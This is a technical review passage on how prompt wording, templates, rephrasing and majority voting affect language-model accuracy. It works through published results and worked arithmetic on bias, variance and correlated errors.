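If some templates were simply better than others, a developer could find the best one and keep it. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis, tested how far this is true. He fine-tuned four models, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen3, and ran them on 11 datasets with 5 to 15 human-written templates each. For each dataset he computed two gaps:

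- The global span is the difference between the best and worst templates' average scores on the whole dataset.
- The local span is the difference between the best and worst templates' scores on a single question, averaged over all questions.

The interaction fraction is 1 − (global span / local span). It is 0 if one template does best on every question and another does worst on every question. It approaches 1 if the best and worst templates change from question to question.

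The interaction fraction averaged 54%, so comparing only the templates' averages misses more than half of the typical gap on a single question. It was over 70% on ANLI, where the model must judge whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither, and on WiC, where it must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It was only 15% on HellaSwag, where the model must choose the most likely continuation of a text, because a few templates did badly on almost every question. Larger models had lower fractions. The fraction was 41% for Qwen3 8B and 66% for Qwen3 0.6B, and it was 53% for the larger Llama model and 57% for the smaller one.

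These percentages compare gaps, so they are not shares of variance like Romanou and colleagues' brittleness score. The local span also tends to grow with the number of templates, since one odd result can widen it. But the number of templates can't fully explain ANLI's higher fraction, because CB, another inference test, also had 15 templates and its average fraction was only 34%. ANLI's difficulty may matter more. A model that is close to guessing has small margins, so almost any template will flip some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, leaving the average about the same.

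A high interaction fraction doesn't necessarily mean that a template affects each question in its own complicated way. Suppose that template A adds 1 to the score for "yes" relative to "no", and template B subtracts 1:

| Question | Correct answer | Neutral score (yes minus no) | With template A | With template B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | +0.5 | +1.5 (correct) | −0.5 (wrong) |
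| 2 | No | −0.5 | +0.5 (wrong) | −1.5 (correct) |

Both templates get half of the questions right, so the global span is 0. The local span is 1, which makes the interaction fraction 100%. Sadrieh argues that reselecting or reweighting templates can't eliminate this kind of sensitivity, and that is true in this example. But each template has the same effect on both questions, and subtracting that effect would correct both errors.

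### Perturbation-induced bias

Zhou and colleagues analyse such shifts for random perturbations. Let x be the internal vector for a clean input, d the random change a perturbation makes to it, and M(x) a number the model computes from x, such as the score for an answer. The perturbation-induced bias at x is the mean of M(x + d) over the random changes d, minus M(x).

It is tempting to assume that random changes cancel out on average and leave the mean where it was. This is true if M is linear and d averages 0, but neural networks are not linear. A standard component is M(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with 0. Suppose that the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability:

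| z | Output with −1 | Output with +1 | Mean | Clean output | Bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The noise averages 0 in every row. At z = 2, the function is a straight line over the range of the noise, so the two changes cancel. At z = 0, the function removes the downward change but keeps the upward one, so the mean moves from 0 to 0.5. Bias can also arise where the function is straight, if d doesn't average 0. For example, quotation marks around every prompt might push the vector in roughly the same direction each time.

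Zhou and colleagues measured these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B on one task with varied formats. For a large proportion of the 4,096 internal values just before the final scores, the mean under perturbation differed from the clean value. In these experiments, the internal vectors for each task varied mainly along four or five directions. Earlier theory, which predicted that random perturbations would usually do little harm to a network, assumes data that vary in a great many independent directions, where random effects tend to cancel. Systematic shifts may therefore matter less on tasks with more varied internal vectors.

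### How far can an output move?

For a set of clean inputs, Zhou and colleagues prove a limit on the change in M's output:

ε = C + cγ√(2n ln(2m/φ))

With probability at least 1 − φ, a random perturbation changes the output by no more than ε on every input in the set. The other symbols are:

- C: an upper limit on the size of the bias, in either direction, over all the clean inputs.
- c: the largest amount by which the noise can change any one coordinate of x.
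- γ: the Lipschitz constant of M, which means that if x moves by a distance r, the output changes by at most γr.
- n: the number of coordinates in x.
- m: the number of clean inputs.
- φ: the accepted probability of failure.

The proof first uses McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result, to limit how far the output is likely to be from its mean, which gives the square-root term. It then adds C because the mean itself can differ from the clean output by up to C. A smaller ε means a more stable output. Zhou and colleagues call ε the "robustness radius", but elsewhere that term often means the size of perturbation a model can withstand, where larger is better.

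A function with Lipschitz constant γ cannot have a bias larger than cγ√n, so the actual bias goes to 0 as γ does, and C can't stay fixed. If C did stay fixed, ε would equal C once the square-root term vanished, and making M less sensitive to its input would never reduce ε below C. This bound also means that, for m = 70 and φ = 0.05, the square-root term is about four times the largest possible bias. Bias can then account for at most about a fifth of ε, so this formula alone doesn't show that bias is the main problem.

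A formula based on variance makes a better case:

ε = C + √(Vm/φ)

Here V is an upper limit on the variance of the change in output, and M needs no Lipschitz constant. If every perturbation lowers an answer's score by exactly 3, the perturbed versions all get the same score, so V = 0 and ε comes entirely from bias.

### Four possible effects on a decision

A large shift doesn't always cause errors. Zhou and colleagues consider a model that assigns an input to class 1 if its score is positive and to class 2 otherwise. One input has a negative clean score and another has a positive one, and both clean answers are correct. Perturbation can move their mean scores in four ways. With clean scores of −2 and +2, they might be:

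| Movement of the means | Mean scores under perturbation | Effect | Can subtracting one constant help? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Towards each other | −0.5 and +0.5 | Both margins shrink | No: what helps one input harms the other |
| Both upwards | +1 and +5 | The first input is now usually misclassified | Yes: subtract 3 |
| Both downwards | −5 and −1 | The second input is now usually misclassified | Yes: subtract −3 |
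| Away from each other | −3 and +3 | Both margins grow | No correction needed |

Subtracting a constant from the score is the same as moving the decision threshold, so it works only when both means have shifted in the same direction.

Zhou and colleagues report all four cases in their experiments. In one set of 24 tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, format changes raised balanced accuracy (which gives each class equal weight) on eight tasks, by up to 5.1 points, and lowered it on the other 16, by up to 55 points. A rise in accuracy isn't enough to show that the means moved apart, because shifting all the scores in one direction could also have improved the results if the threshold was badly placed.

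### Does the theory apply to text?

The formula with γ assumes that a perturbation adds bounded noise to x, independently in each coordinate, but a text edit such as a typo replaces whole tokens, which changes many coordinates together. It may also change the number of tokens, so that the original and perturbed inputs differ in length. Taking x from a later point in the model, such as the vector at the last token, avoids this difference because that vector always has the same number of coordinates. The change d is then the difference between two vectors, but its coordinates are still not independent.

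An extension of the theory allows dependent noise, including noise that varies with the input, but assumes that the noise is not too concentrated. Within a chosen region, the probability of any set of outcomes can be at most a fixed multiple of its probability under evenly spread noise. A finite list of possible edits violates this condition. Each possible edit leads to one exact point with positive probability, but evenly spread noise has probability 0 of hitting that point, and any multiple of 0 is 0. At best, the extension is an approximation for edits so numerous and varied that they nearly fill the region.

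The variance formula is more likely to apply to text because it uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. It therefore allows dependent coordinates and a finite list of edits. But it requires limits on the bias and the variance, and in practice researchers have to estimate these from a sample of perturbations. The estimates may be wrong if users make different kinds of changes from those in the sample.

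### Averaging reduces variance but leaves bias

Which remedies can work depends on how much of the change in output is variance and how much is bias. For one input, the average squared distance between the perturbed output and the clean output is bias² + variance. Averaging the outputs for k independently chosen versions of the input reduces this to bias² + variance/k, so adding versions shrinks the variance term but leaves the bias unchanged.

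Suppose that the correct answer wins whenever the margin is positive, and that the margin varies across versions in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. Averaging 16 versions reduces the standard deviation to 0.5:

| Mean margin across versions | Chance of error with one version | Chance of error with the average of 16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | 31% | 2% |
| −1 | 69% | 98% |

If the clean margin was +1 in both rows, the first row has only variance, so averaging removes almost all the errors. In the second row, perturbation has also shifted the mean by −2, so averaging makes the wrong answer nearly certain. Correcting the second row requires either subtracting the shift or training the model so that it no longer occurs. Subtracting the shift on new questions, whose correct answers are unknown, requires predicting the shift from other questions.

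## Is one better rewording enough?

The simplest way to use harmless variation is to replace the input with one version that the model handles better. A developer can correct typos and other noise before the model answers, or have a model restate each question more clearly. For a task with fixed instructions, the developer can try many prompt templates on questions with known answers and keep the best one. None of these methods changes the model, and each produces a single answer.

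### Cleaning the input

In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) compared cleaning with several alternatives. They damaged only the instructions, not the texts to be classified. They tested Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large on judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a passage answers a question, and whether a film review is positive. Some damaged instructions contained misspellings, such as "Evaluane" for "Evaluate", and others contained replacement words, such as "Estimating the emotion" for "Evaluate the sentiment".

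In self-denoising, the model first repairs the damaged instruction, guided by a few examples of repairs, and then uses the result for the task. An iterative version repeats the repair until the text stops changing, up to five times. Agrawal and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on 2,900 pairs of damaged and clean texts to make it better at repairs. The alternatives were:

- Ensembling: the model writes several repaired instructions, answers with each, and takes a majority vote.
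- Representation alignment: training brings the model's internal vector for a damaged instruction closer to the vector for the clean one.
- Perplexity smoothing: software replaces the most important words with more predictable ones.

The table gives the performance drop rate (the share of clean accuracy lost):

| Method | Misspellings | Replaced words | Average reduction in the drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
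| No remedy | 0.077 | 0.174 | |
| Perplexity smoothing | 0.110 | 0.182 | −16.3% |
| Ensembling | 0.037 | 0.130 | 33.3% |
| Representation alignment | 0.053 | 0.113 | 33.8% |
| Self-denoising | 0.016 | 0.130 | 41.7% |
| Iterative self-denoising | 0.015 | 0.125 | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuned iterative self-denoising | 0.030 | 0.072 | 59.2% |

Self-denoising removed about four fifths of the loss from misspellings but only a quarter of the loss from replaced words, probably because a replaced word, as in "Estimating the emotion", leaves no spelling mistake for the model to notice. Ensembling did equally well on replaced words, so self-denoising had a better average only because it handled misspellings better. The ensemble voted over random variants of the same repair, which is a weak test of voting over real paraphrases. Fine-tuning gave the best average, but some of the training pairs came from the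 same library as the test instructions, which may have helped.

Perplexity smoothing made results worse. A more predictable word may not be the one the writer meant, even though models tend to handle predictable text better.

Agrawal and colleagues searched for the perturbations that lowered accuracy most, so these perturbations are not benign. The methods might rank differently on random mistakes. The result for misspellings probably holds for random typos too, since they should be no harder to repair than typos chosen to lower accuracy.

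Cleaning the input can at best restore the accuracy that the noise removed, and it can also add errors. Someone who writes "hydroxazine" probably means hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, but could mean hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure. If the cleaner picks the wrong drug, the answering model gets a correctly spelt question about that drug, with no sign that the name was uncertain.

### Restating the question

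A model can also misread a question that has no mistakes in it. In *Rephrase and Respond*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give the example of asking GPT-4 whether Mother Teresa was born in an even month, which it could take to mean a month with an even number of days. They addressed this by telling the model to rephrase and expand the question, then answer it in the same reply. In a two-step variant, one model writes the new question and another receives it together with the original, so that the second model can potentially detect a bad rewrite.

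This raised GPT-4's average accuracy on ten tasks from 64.95% to 89.77%. Most of the gain came from six tasks that involved checking whether birth dates were even, joining the last letters of names, and tracking coin flips. Average accuracy rose by 39 points on those six and by 3.5 points on the other four. On CSQA, a common-sense test, accuracy rose from 84.09% to 85.45%, but one of four alternative wordings of the request to rephrase lowered it to 83.33%.

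Clearer wording may not be the main cause of the large gains, because the model also writes more text before it answers. An expanded version of "join the last letters of these four names" may already set out the steps, and Deng and colleagues note that worked examples of those steps can bring a model to 100% on the two-name version of the task.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Task, Different Statement*, controlled for this by asking for step-by-step reasoning in every condition, including with the original question. They tested eight models, among them GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,064 problems in mathematics, logic and programming. A model rewrote each problem in three ways, without seeing the answer:

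- Decomposition lists the subgoals but does not solve them.
- Typed reformulation presents the task as a different kind of problem, such as planning or checking.
- Concept reduction removes narrative detail, at three levels of abstraction.

Decomposition gives the fairest estimate of an average effect because each problem had only one such rewrite, so the result couldn't come from picking the best of several. Decomposition raised mean accuracy from 56.0% to 60.5%. GPT-4o-mini gained 19.3 points, while the other seven models gained 2.4 on average, and one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, lost 2.7. The effect also varied by problem type. On classification problems, decomposition raised accuracy by 16.7 points, while typed reformulation lowered it by 23.6.

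Other recent results are also mixed. *RePro* (2026) tested models on problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, and on rewritten versions that had passed checks of their validity and answers. Many models, especially small ones, did worse on the rewrites, and Qwen2-1.5B lost 21.1 points on the easiest problems. Some of the drop may have occurred because the models had seen the original problems in training. Other models improved, often because the rewrite clarified a condition or standardised the notation. *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context* (2026) reports an average gain of 13 points from rewritten questions, but the method also uses added context, so the wording may not be the only cause.

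### Why do model-written paraphrases do so little harm?

GPT-4o's paraphrases did little harm to most models' performance in the *Brittlebench* tests. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a rewriting model may standardise the wording or produce text that models favour. They also allow that models may be robust to free rewording. They didn't test any of these explanations.

If the benefit comes from standard wording, a careful human editor could provide it too, but if models favour model-written text, only a model's rewrite would work. Romanou and colleagues mention an earlier study in which human-written rewordings of instructions consistently lowered performance, and either explanation could account for that result.

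Two of their results fit neither explanation well. GPT-5 lost between 4.6 and 5.7 points on the paraphrases, although GPT-4o comes from the same company. It also lost 3.7 points when the only change was extra space around punctuation, so it may have been sensitive to almost any change. Llama 3.1 70B gained about two points from paraphrases when the prompt had no solved examples but lost three to four when it had them, although easier wording should have helped in both cases.

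In *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) tested whether a paraphrase works better if it resembles the training data. For each prompt, they searched a web corpus of 350 billion tokens for the closest match. They found no evidence that the better paraphrases had closer matches, though the corpus was only a stand-in for the models' training data.

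### Gains chosen in hindsight

Wahle and colleagues mainly studied which kinds of paraphrase improve a prompt. They applied 26 kinds of change, such as new vocabulary or a different sentence structure, to the prompts for 120 tasks and tested five open models. They report median potential gains of up to 13.4% for Gemma 7B, 6.7% for Mixtral 8x7B and 5.5% for Llama 3 8B. If someone always picked the best prompt, the gain for Llama 3 8B would be 21.1%.

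A user would gain less, because finding the helpful changes requires the scores. Over all models and changes, the median upside was 1.16% and the median downside 0.87%, so a paraphrase chosen without the scores would make little difference on average. Some of the successful changes also did more than reword the prompt. One replaced "Determine how people feel about this text" with an instruction to decide whether the sentiment is positive, negative or neutral, which gives the model the possible answers.

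The paraphrase with the highest score may also owe its lead to luck. Suppose that 26 paraphrases are equally good, and that for any two of them, one is right and the other wrong on a fifth of the questions. On a test of 200 questions, the number that Wahle and colleagues required for each task, the difference between two scores has a variance of 0.2/200. Each paraphrase contributes half of that variance, so each score has a standard deviation of √(0.2/400), or 2.2 points. The highest of 26 such scores will be about 4.4 points too high on average, and that advantage disappears on new questions.

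Choosing the best version separately for each question inflates the result further. A coin tossed six times gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question at least once 98% of the time. Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy would rise from 56.0% to 83.6% if someone could always pick a version that the model answers correctly. Their checks with GPT-4o-mini show how much of such a gain comes from extra attempts:

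| What counts as success | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| The answer to the original is correct | 43.7% |
| Any of six answers to the original is correct | 54.8% |
| Any answer to the original or five ordinary paraphrases is correct | 60.3% |
| Any answer to the original or the structured rewrites is correct | 76.0% |

Six attempts at the unchanged question add 11.1 points, about two thirds of the 16.6 that ordinary paraphrases appear to add. The structured rewrites do much better, so they probably help in some cases where extra attempts wouldn't. But it is hard to know in advance which rewrite to use.

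Zhang and colleagues tested this on another 1,064 problems. In one condition, GPT-4o read only the problem, then chose a rewrite or kept the original. It rewrote about a fifth of the problems, and accuracy on those fell by 5.6 points. In another condition, GPT-4o also had a table of which rewrites had suited which types of problem in the first set, and it kept the original when in doubt. It again rewrote about a fifth, and accuracy on those rose by 11.0 points.

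Over all the problems, the informed choice raised mean accuracy from 61.7% to 63.8%. Llama 3.1 8B gained 5.9 points and GPT-5-mini gained 0.1. Some figures for the uninformed choice are inconsistent. The paper reports that Llama 3.1 8B lost only one point on the fifth of problems that were rewritten, but then its overall score could not have fallen by the reported 6.7 points. The figures for the informed choice are consistent, but the new problems came from the same eight benchmarks, so the results are weak evidence about other kinds of task.

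### Searching for the best template

A template search avoids the problem of hindsight if the developer scores the winning template on questions not used to choose it. Usually, the developer has a model propose several wordings, scores each on labelled examples, and asks for variations on the best ones until the scores stop improving. As Deng and colleagues point out, this takes too much computation to repeat for every question, but finding a template requires only one search per task.

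Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, show how much the choice can matter. Their result dates from 2023. They had a version of GPT-4 judge whether documents were relevant to a search, and compared its labels with those of trained human assessors on 3,000 pairs of queries and documents. Their measure was Cohen's κ:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

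If two labellers agree on 80% of items and would agree on 50% by chance, for example, κ is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

They first built 32 templates by including or leaving out five optional parts, and κ ranged from 0.20 to 0.64. Asking the model to rate topicality and trustworthiness before giving an overall score raised κ by 0.21 on average. Giving it the role of a search quality rater, a common prompting technique, lowered κ by 0.04. They then wrote 42 paraphrases of the best template. The 95% interval for κ across these ran from 0.50 to 0.71, although the task and documents were the same. For comparison, two groups of trained human assessors in an earlier study had a κ of 0.52.

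To see whether the best paraphrase did best only by chance, Thomas and colleagues split the 3,000 pairs into random halves 1,000 times. Each time they chose the best paraphrase on one half and tested it on the other. The chosen paraphrase beat the original wording in 989 splits, and the same paraphrase was chosen in 838. This is good evidence that the improvement was real for this collection. But there were only 250 queries, so most must have appeared in both halves, and the test is weaker evidence for new queries.

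The best paraphrase may also have changed the task slightly. The original prompt defines a score of 1 as "relevant, may be partly helpful but might contain other irrelevant content", while a paraphrase with a κ of 0.72 calls it "some match". If this moved the model's threshold for relevance closer to the assessors', κ would rise even if the model did not interpret the documents any better.

### What can still go wrong?

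The best template for a task is best only on average. Sadrieh's comparison of templates, described in the previous section, suggests that another template would often do better on a particular question. Restating each question separately avoids this problem, but requires an extra model call and risks a bad rewrite.

Many rewrites keep the original meaning only in certain contexts. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) gives the example of "We met at the club" and "We met at the nightclub", which differ in meaning if the club is, say, a sports club. In one failure reported by Zhang and colleagues, the original question asked how a typical person would judge the cause of an event at work. The rewrite turned it into a policy evaluation with extra detail. GPT-4o-mini answered the original correctly but got the rewrite wrong.

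A model that misreads a question may include the misreading in its rewrite. If it interprets "even month" as a month with an even number of days, it could rephrase the question as "Did the month of Mother Teresa's birth have an even number of days?" The new question is clear, but answering it correctly gives the user the wrong answer. A stronger model may write better questions. Vicuna 13B, a small open model, scored 3.6 to 5 points higher on five tasks with GPT-4's rewrites than with its own. But anyone with access to the stronger model could usually ask it for the answer directly.

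The best wording for one model can work poorly for another. On summarisation tasks, Wahle and colleagues found that changes to word forms, such as a different modal verb, raised Command R+'s performance by 23.6% but lowered Llama 3 8B's by 16.4% and Gemma 7B's by 16.1%. A developer who changes the model or the task therefore has to repeat the search with suitable labelled examples, and should include the original wording among the candidates.

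## When does voting over rewordings correct errors?

A developer who can't tell which wording of a question works best can have the model answer several wordings separately, then take a vote by returning the most common answer. This is a form of test-time augmentation, which combines a model's answers to several versions of an input without changing the model. Self-consistency is similar, but it samples several answers to one unchanged input at a temperature above 0. The same arithmetic applies to voting in both methods, and under some conditions a vote adds more errors than it removes.

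### The arithmetic of a vote

Take a question with two possible answers, and let p be the probability that the model answers a randomly chosen version correctly. With p = 0.6 and five independent versions, the majority is correct if the model gets at least three right:

| Correct answers | Number of ways | Probability of each way | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 of 5 | 10 | 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.03456 | 0.3456 |
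| 4 of 5 | 5 | 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 0.05184 | 0.2592 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 0.6⁵ = 0.07776 | 0.0778 |

The totals add up to 0.683, so five votes raise accuracy from 60% to 68.3%. With p = 0.4, the same calculation gives 0.317, so five votes lower accuracy from 40% to 31.7%. Going from one vote to two doesn't change accuracy if a coin toss settles ties, because the probability of a correct result is p² + p(1 − p) = p.

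Voting over many calls converges on the model's most common answer, whether or not that answer is correct. When there are more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half of the votes. If the model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and two wrong answers 30% of the time each, a large enough vote will be right. But it will be wrong if any single wrong answer is more common than the correct one. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from fact-checking in which a single call to GPT-3.5 returned the correct verdict 34% of the time and one particular wrong verdict 56% of the time. A vote over a very large number of those calls is almost never right.

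### Easy and hard questions in one test

Most tests contain questions on both sides of the line. Suppose that p is 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.4 on the other half:

| Votes | Accuracy where p = 0.9 | Accuracy where p = 0.4 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.400 | 0.650 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.352 | 0.662 |
| 5 | 0.991 | 0.317 | 0.654 |
| 7 | 0.997 | 0.290 | 0.644 |
| 15 | 1.000 | 0.213 | 0.607 |
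| Limit | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |

Three votes are slightly better than one, but seven are worse than one. The reason is that two extra votes can overturn a result only if one answer leads by a single vote and both new votes go to the other. If there are 2M − 1 votes so far, adding two changes the accuracy by

C(2M − 1, M) · (p(1 − p))^M · (2p − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The change is positive if p is above 0.5 and negative if it is below. Going from one vote to three adds 0.072 on the easy questions and takes 0.048 from the hard ones. Going from three to five adds only 0.019 and takes 0.035. By then the easy questions have almost nothing left to gain, while the hard ones still have plenty to lose.

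Chen and colleagues derive the number of calls at which accuracy peaks in a mixture like this one. If a share α of the questions has p = p₁ (above 0.5) and the rest have p = p₂ (below 0.5), the peak is at about

K* = 2 · ln[(α/(1 − α)) · (2p₁ − 1)/(1 − 2p₂)] / ln[p₂(1 − p₂)/(p₁(1 − p₁))]

In the example this is 2 · ln 4 / ln 2.67, or 2.8, which rounds to three votes. If fewer than 40% of the questions were easy, even three votes would do worse than one. (A theorem printed in the same paper predicts that accuracy on this mixture would only rise, which the table contradicts. Its proof reverses an inequality: when p₁ + p₂ is greater than 1, p₁(1 − p₁) is smaller than p₂(1 − p₂), not larger.)

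The rise and fall also occurs with a real model. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 on four multiple-choice benchmarks and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. On 500 claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking benchmark, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of calls went from 2 to 1,000. When they scored easy and hard questions separately, accuracy kept rising on the easy ones and falling on the hard ones. An earlier version of the paper, *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?*, shows the same pattern for college mathematics, where 58% of the questions were hard for GPT-3.5. Even when the vote excluded answers the model had judged wrong, accuracy on high-school physics still changed direction, falling at first and then rising. Far fewer of these questions would be hard for a current model, so its accuracy would peak later or not at all, but more calls would still lower its accuracy on any question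 where it favours a wrong answer.

### Variance from wording and variance from sampling

So far, p has reflected both which version the model receives and which answer it samples for that version. Separating these two sources of chance shows what rewording can do that self-consistency cannot.

Take a yes-or-no question and score each call 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The majority says "yes" if the average score is above 0.5, so a vote is a kind of average. Let W be the variance that comes from the wording and S the variance that comes from sampling. If n calls are divided equally among m randomly chosen wordings, the variance of the average is

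W/m + S/n

With W = 0.04, S = 0.16 and eight calls:

| Wordings | Calls per wording | Wording part | Sampling part | Total variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.025 |

Self-consistency uses one wording, so it can reduce only the sampling variance. Even a million calls would leave a variance of 0.04, more than with eight calls that each use a different wording. At temperature 0 there is no sampling variance, so repeating the question gives the same answer.

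Lower variance makes the vote more likely to return the model's usual answer, which is useful only if that answer is correct. Suppose the model does well on some wordings of a question and badly on others. In the first row below, it has a 90% chance of answering correctly on 60% of the wordings and a 15% chance on the rest, for an average of 0.6. In the second row, it has an 85% chance on 40% of the wordings and a 10% chance on the rest, for an average of 0.4.

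| Average p over all wordings | One call | Five calls with one random wording | Five calls with five random wordings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.606 | 0.683 |
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.394 | 0.317 |

Repeating one wording five times makes little difference in either row because the answers mostly agree. Five different wordings give five independent chances to answer correctly, so voting over them corrects errors in the first row and creates errors in the second.

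These comparisons assume that the single wording is no better than the rest. If the original is better than its rewordings, replacing it can lower accuracy. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time on the original and 55% of the time on the rewordings. Voting over five rewordings gives 59.3%, which is worse than asking the original question once, and much worse than the 68.3% from voting over five independent answers to the original. The extra variety helps only if the rewordings are about as accurate as the original. This is a reason to vote over careful paraphrases rather than versions with added typos, which usually lower accuracy.

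Instead of voting, software can average the model's scores for each answer across the versions. Suppose the correct answer's margin over the wrong one is +3 on one version and −0.5 on each of two others. Voting picks the wrong answer two to one, but averaging picks the correct one because the average margin is +0.67. With margins of −3, +0.5 and +0.5, voting is right and averaging is wrong. Neither method removes bias caused by the rewording itself.

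### Errors that all the versions share

The idea that voting can correct errors dates back at least to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. The theorem applies to jurors who choose independently between two verdicts, each with the same probability p of being right. If p is above 0.5, the majority's chance of being right increases with the size of the jury and approaches 1. If p is below 0.5, that chance approaches 0 as the jury grows.

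A model's answers to different versions of a question often share errors because the same model produces them all. If it wrongly learned from its training data that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will probably answer "Sydney" however the question is worded. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on a test, but gets 15% of the questions wrong in every version. On the other 85%, its answers to different versions are independent, and each is right with probability 0.8/0.85, or about 0.94. If all its errors were independent, a majority vote over five versions would be right 94.2% of the time. The actual figure is 84.8%, and adding more votes cannot raise it above 85%.

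The loss from correlation has a simple formula when the answers all have the same variance and every pair has the same correlation ρ. The average of n such answers has the same variance as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so with ρ = 0.5 even a thousand votes are worth only about two. The formula also accounts for the eight calls with one wording above. The shared wording contributes 0.04 of a total variance of 0.20, so ρ is 0.2, and the eight calls are worth 8/2.4, or about 3.3 independent ones.

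Strong models appear to repeat many of their errors across versions of a question. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 questions from each of four financial datasets, three of them based on professional exams. They changed each question in up to ten ways, with three variants of each, and compared the answers. In 60% of errors, the model's answers were highly consistent across the variants, and in 77.7% of those cases it gave the same wrong answer every time. These cases make up about 47% of all errors (0.60 × 0.777), and a vote over those variants could not have corrected any of them.

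Some of the ten changes, such as negating the question or adding distracting text, aren't benign variations. For paraphrases alone, 68.5% of the highly consistent errors were identical in every variant. The figure was 69.7% when the question stayed the same and only the request to reason about it varied. Paraphrasing the question therefore changed these errors only slightly more often than repeating it did.

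Adding a second model may not help much either. If the two models' errors were independent, both would have been wrong on about 45 of the 4,264 items they shared. Both were wrong on 282, and on 159 of these both were consistently wrong. The paper's reported ratio of 3.54 uses the 159 figure. Much of the overlap may reflect difficulty, since a hard question is hard for most models, but shared errors weaken a vote just as much as if the models had learned the same misconception.

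Self-consistency shows the same pattern on the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), voting over five samples corrected 18 of GPT-5's answers to 1,037 questions and made no correct answers wrong. When the leading models erred, they usually chose the same wrong answer all five times, so voting could rarely help. Small models gained more, between 3.9 and 4.9 points, but voting also made many of their correct answers wrong. For one model with 7 billion parameters, it corrected 98 answers and made 58 wrong.

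### Evidence that voting can hurt small models

Voting is riskier for small models because they are more likely to favour a wrong answer. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured this on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA with 198 four-option science questions. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B answered each question about 64 times, with the same prompt and a temperature of 0.7. For each question, Bahuguna compared the accuracy of one answer with that of a vote over 64.

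| Model | Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | Average accuracy, one answer | Average accuracy, 64 votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.6% | 34.2% | 36.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.7% | 27.3% | 31.3% |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but raised the average, because the gains were larger than the losses. Suppose a model answers three questions correctly 10% of the time and a fourth correctly 50% of the time, and the correct answer is the most common one only on the fourth. A large vote takes accuracy to 0% on the first three and 100% on the fourth, so the average rises from 20% to 25%.

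The 56.6% is therefore less bad than it sounds, because it largely reflects that Qwen's most common answer was usually wrong on this test. Qwen's vote over 64 was wrong on about 63% of the questions, and on almost all of those Qwen had occasionally given the correct answer, so voting could lower its accuracy. Some individual losses were still large, up to 47 points. Llama's results are weaker evidence because its starting accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

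The questions varied widely in difficulty for both models, as Chen and colleagues' explanation requires, but average accuracy didn't show the rise and fall they describe. On the 151 questions Bahuguna held out to confirm the results, Qwen's average accuracy stayed within about half a point however many votes were used. A mixture of easy and hard questions makes a decline possible, but whether it occurs depends on the proportions. Chen and colleagues also suggest estimating the best number of calls from a few samples. Bahuguna rebuilt such an estimator and found that its apparent advantage over a simpler method depended on which samples were used, so the study doesn't establish that the estimator works.

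Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, studied even smaller models, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B. They tested each model at normal precision and in a compressed 4-bit form on 200 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks, for eight combinations in all. They compared the answer to each problem at temperature 0 with a vote over five samples at temperature 0.7. Depending on the combination, the vote turned a correct answer into a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of problems, and a wrong answer into a correct one on 4% to 12.5%. Overall, voting raised accuracy by 1.5 to 7 points in seven combinations and lowered it by 3 points in the eighth, compressed Qwen on competition mathematics.

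That loss could easily be chance. It comes from 14 spoiled answers and 8 corrected ones, and 22 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 29% of the time. The comparison also changes the temperature as well as adding a vote, and an answer sampled at temperature 0.7 may be worse than one at temperature 0 even without a vote. But the spoiled answers are well documented. Across the models, 80% to 90% of them won with no more than two of the five votes, and in 42% to 67% of cases the correct answer was among the five and lost. The five samples from uncompressed Qwen contained 3.8 different answers on average. When votes are this scattered, the winner depends heavily on luck, and a larger vote would help if the model gives the correct answer more often than any other. Yang and colleagues expect larger votes to do less harm, but they didn't test any.

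### What changes when the wording varies?

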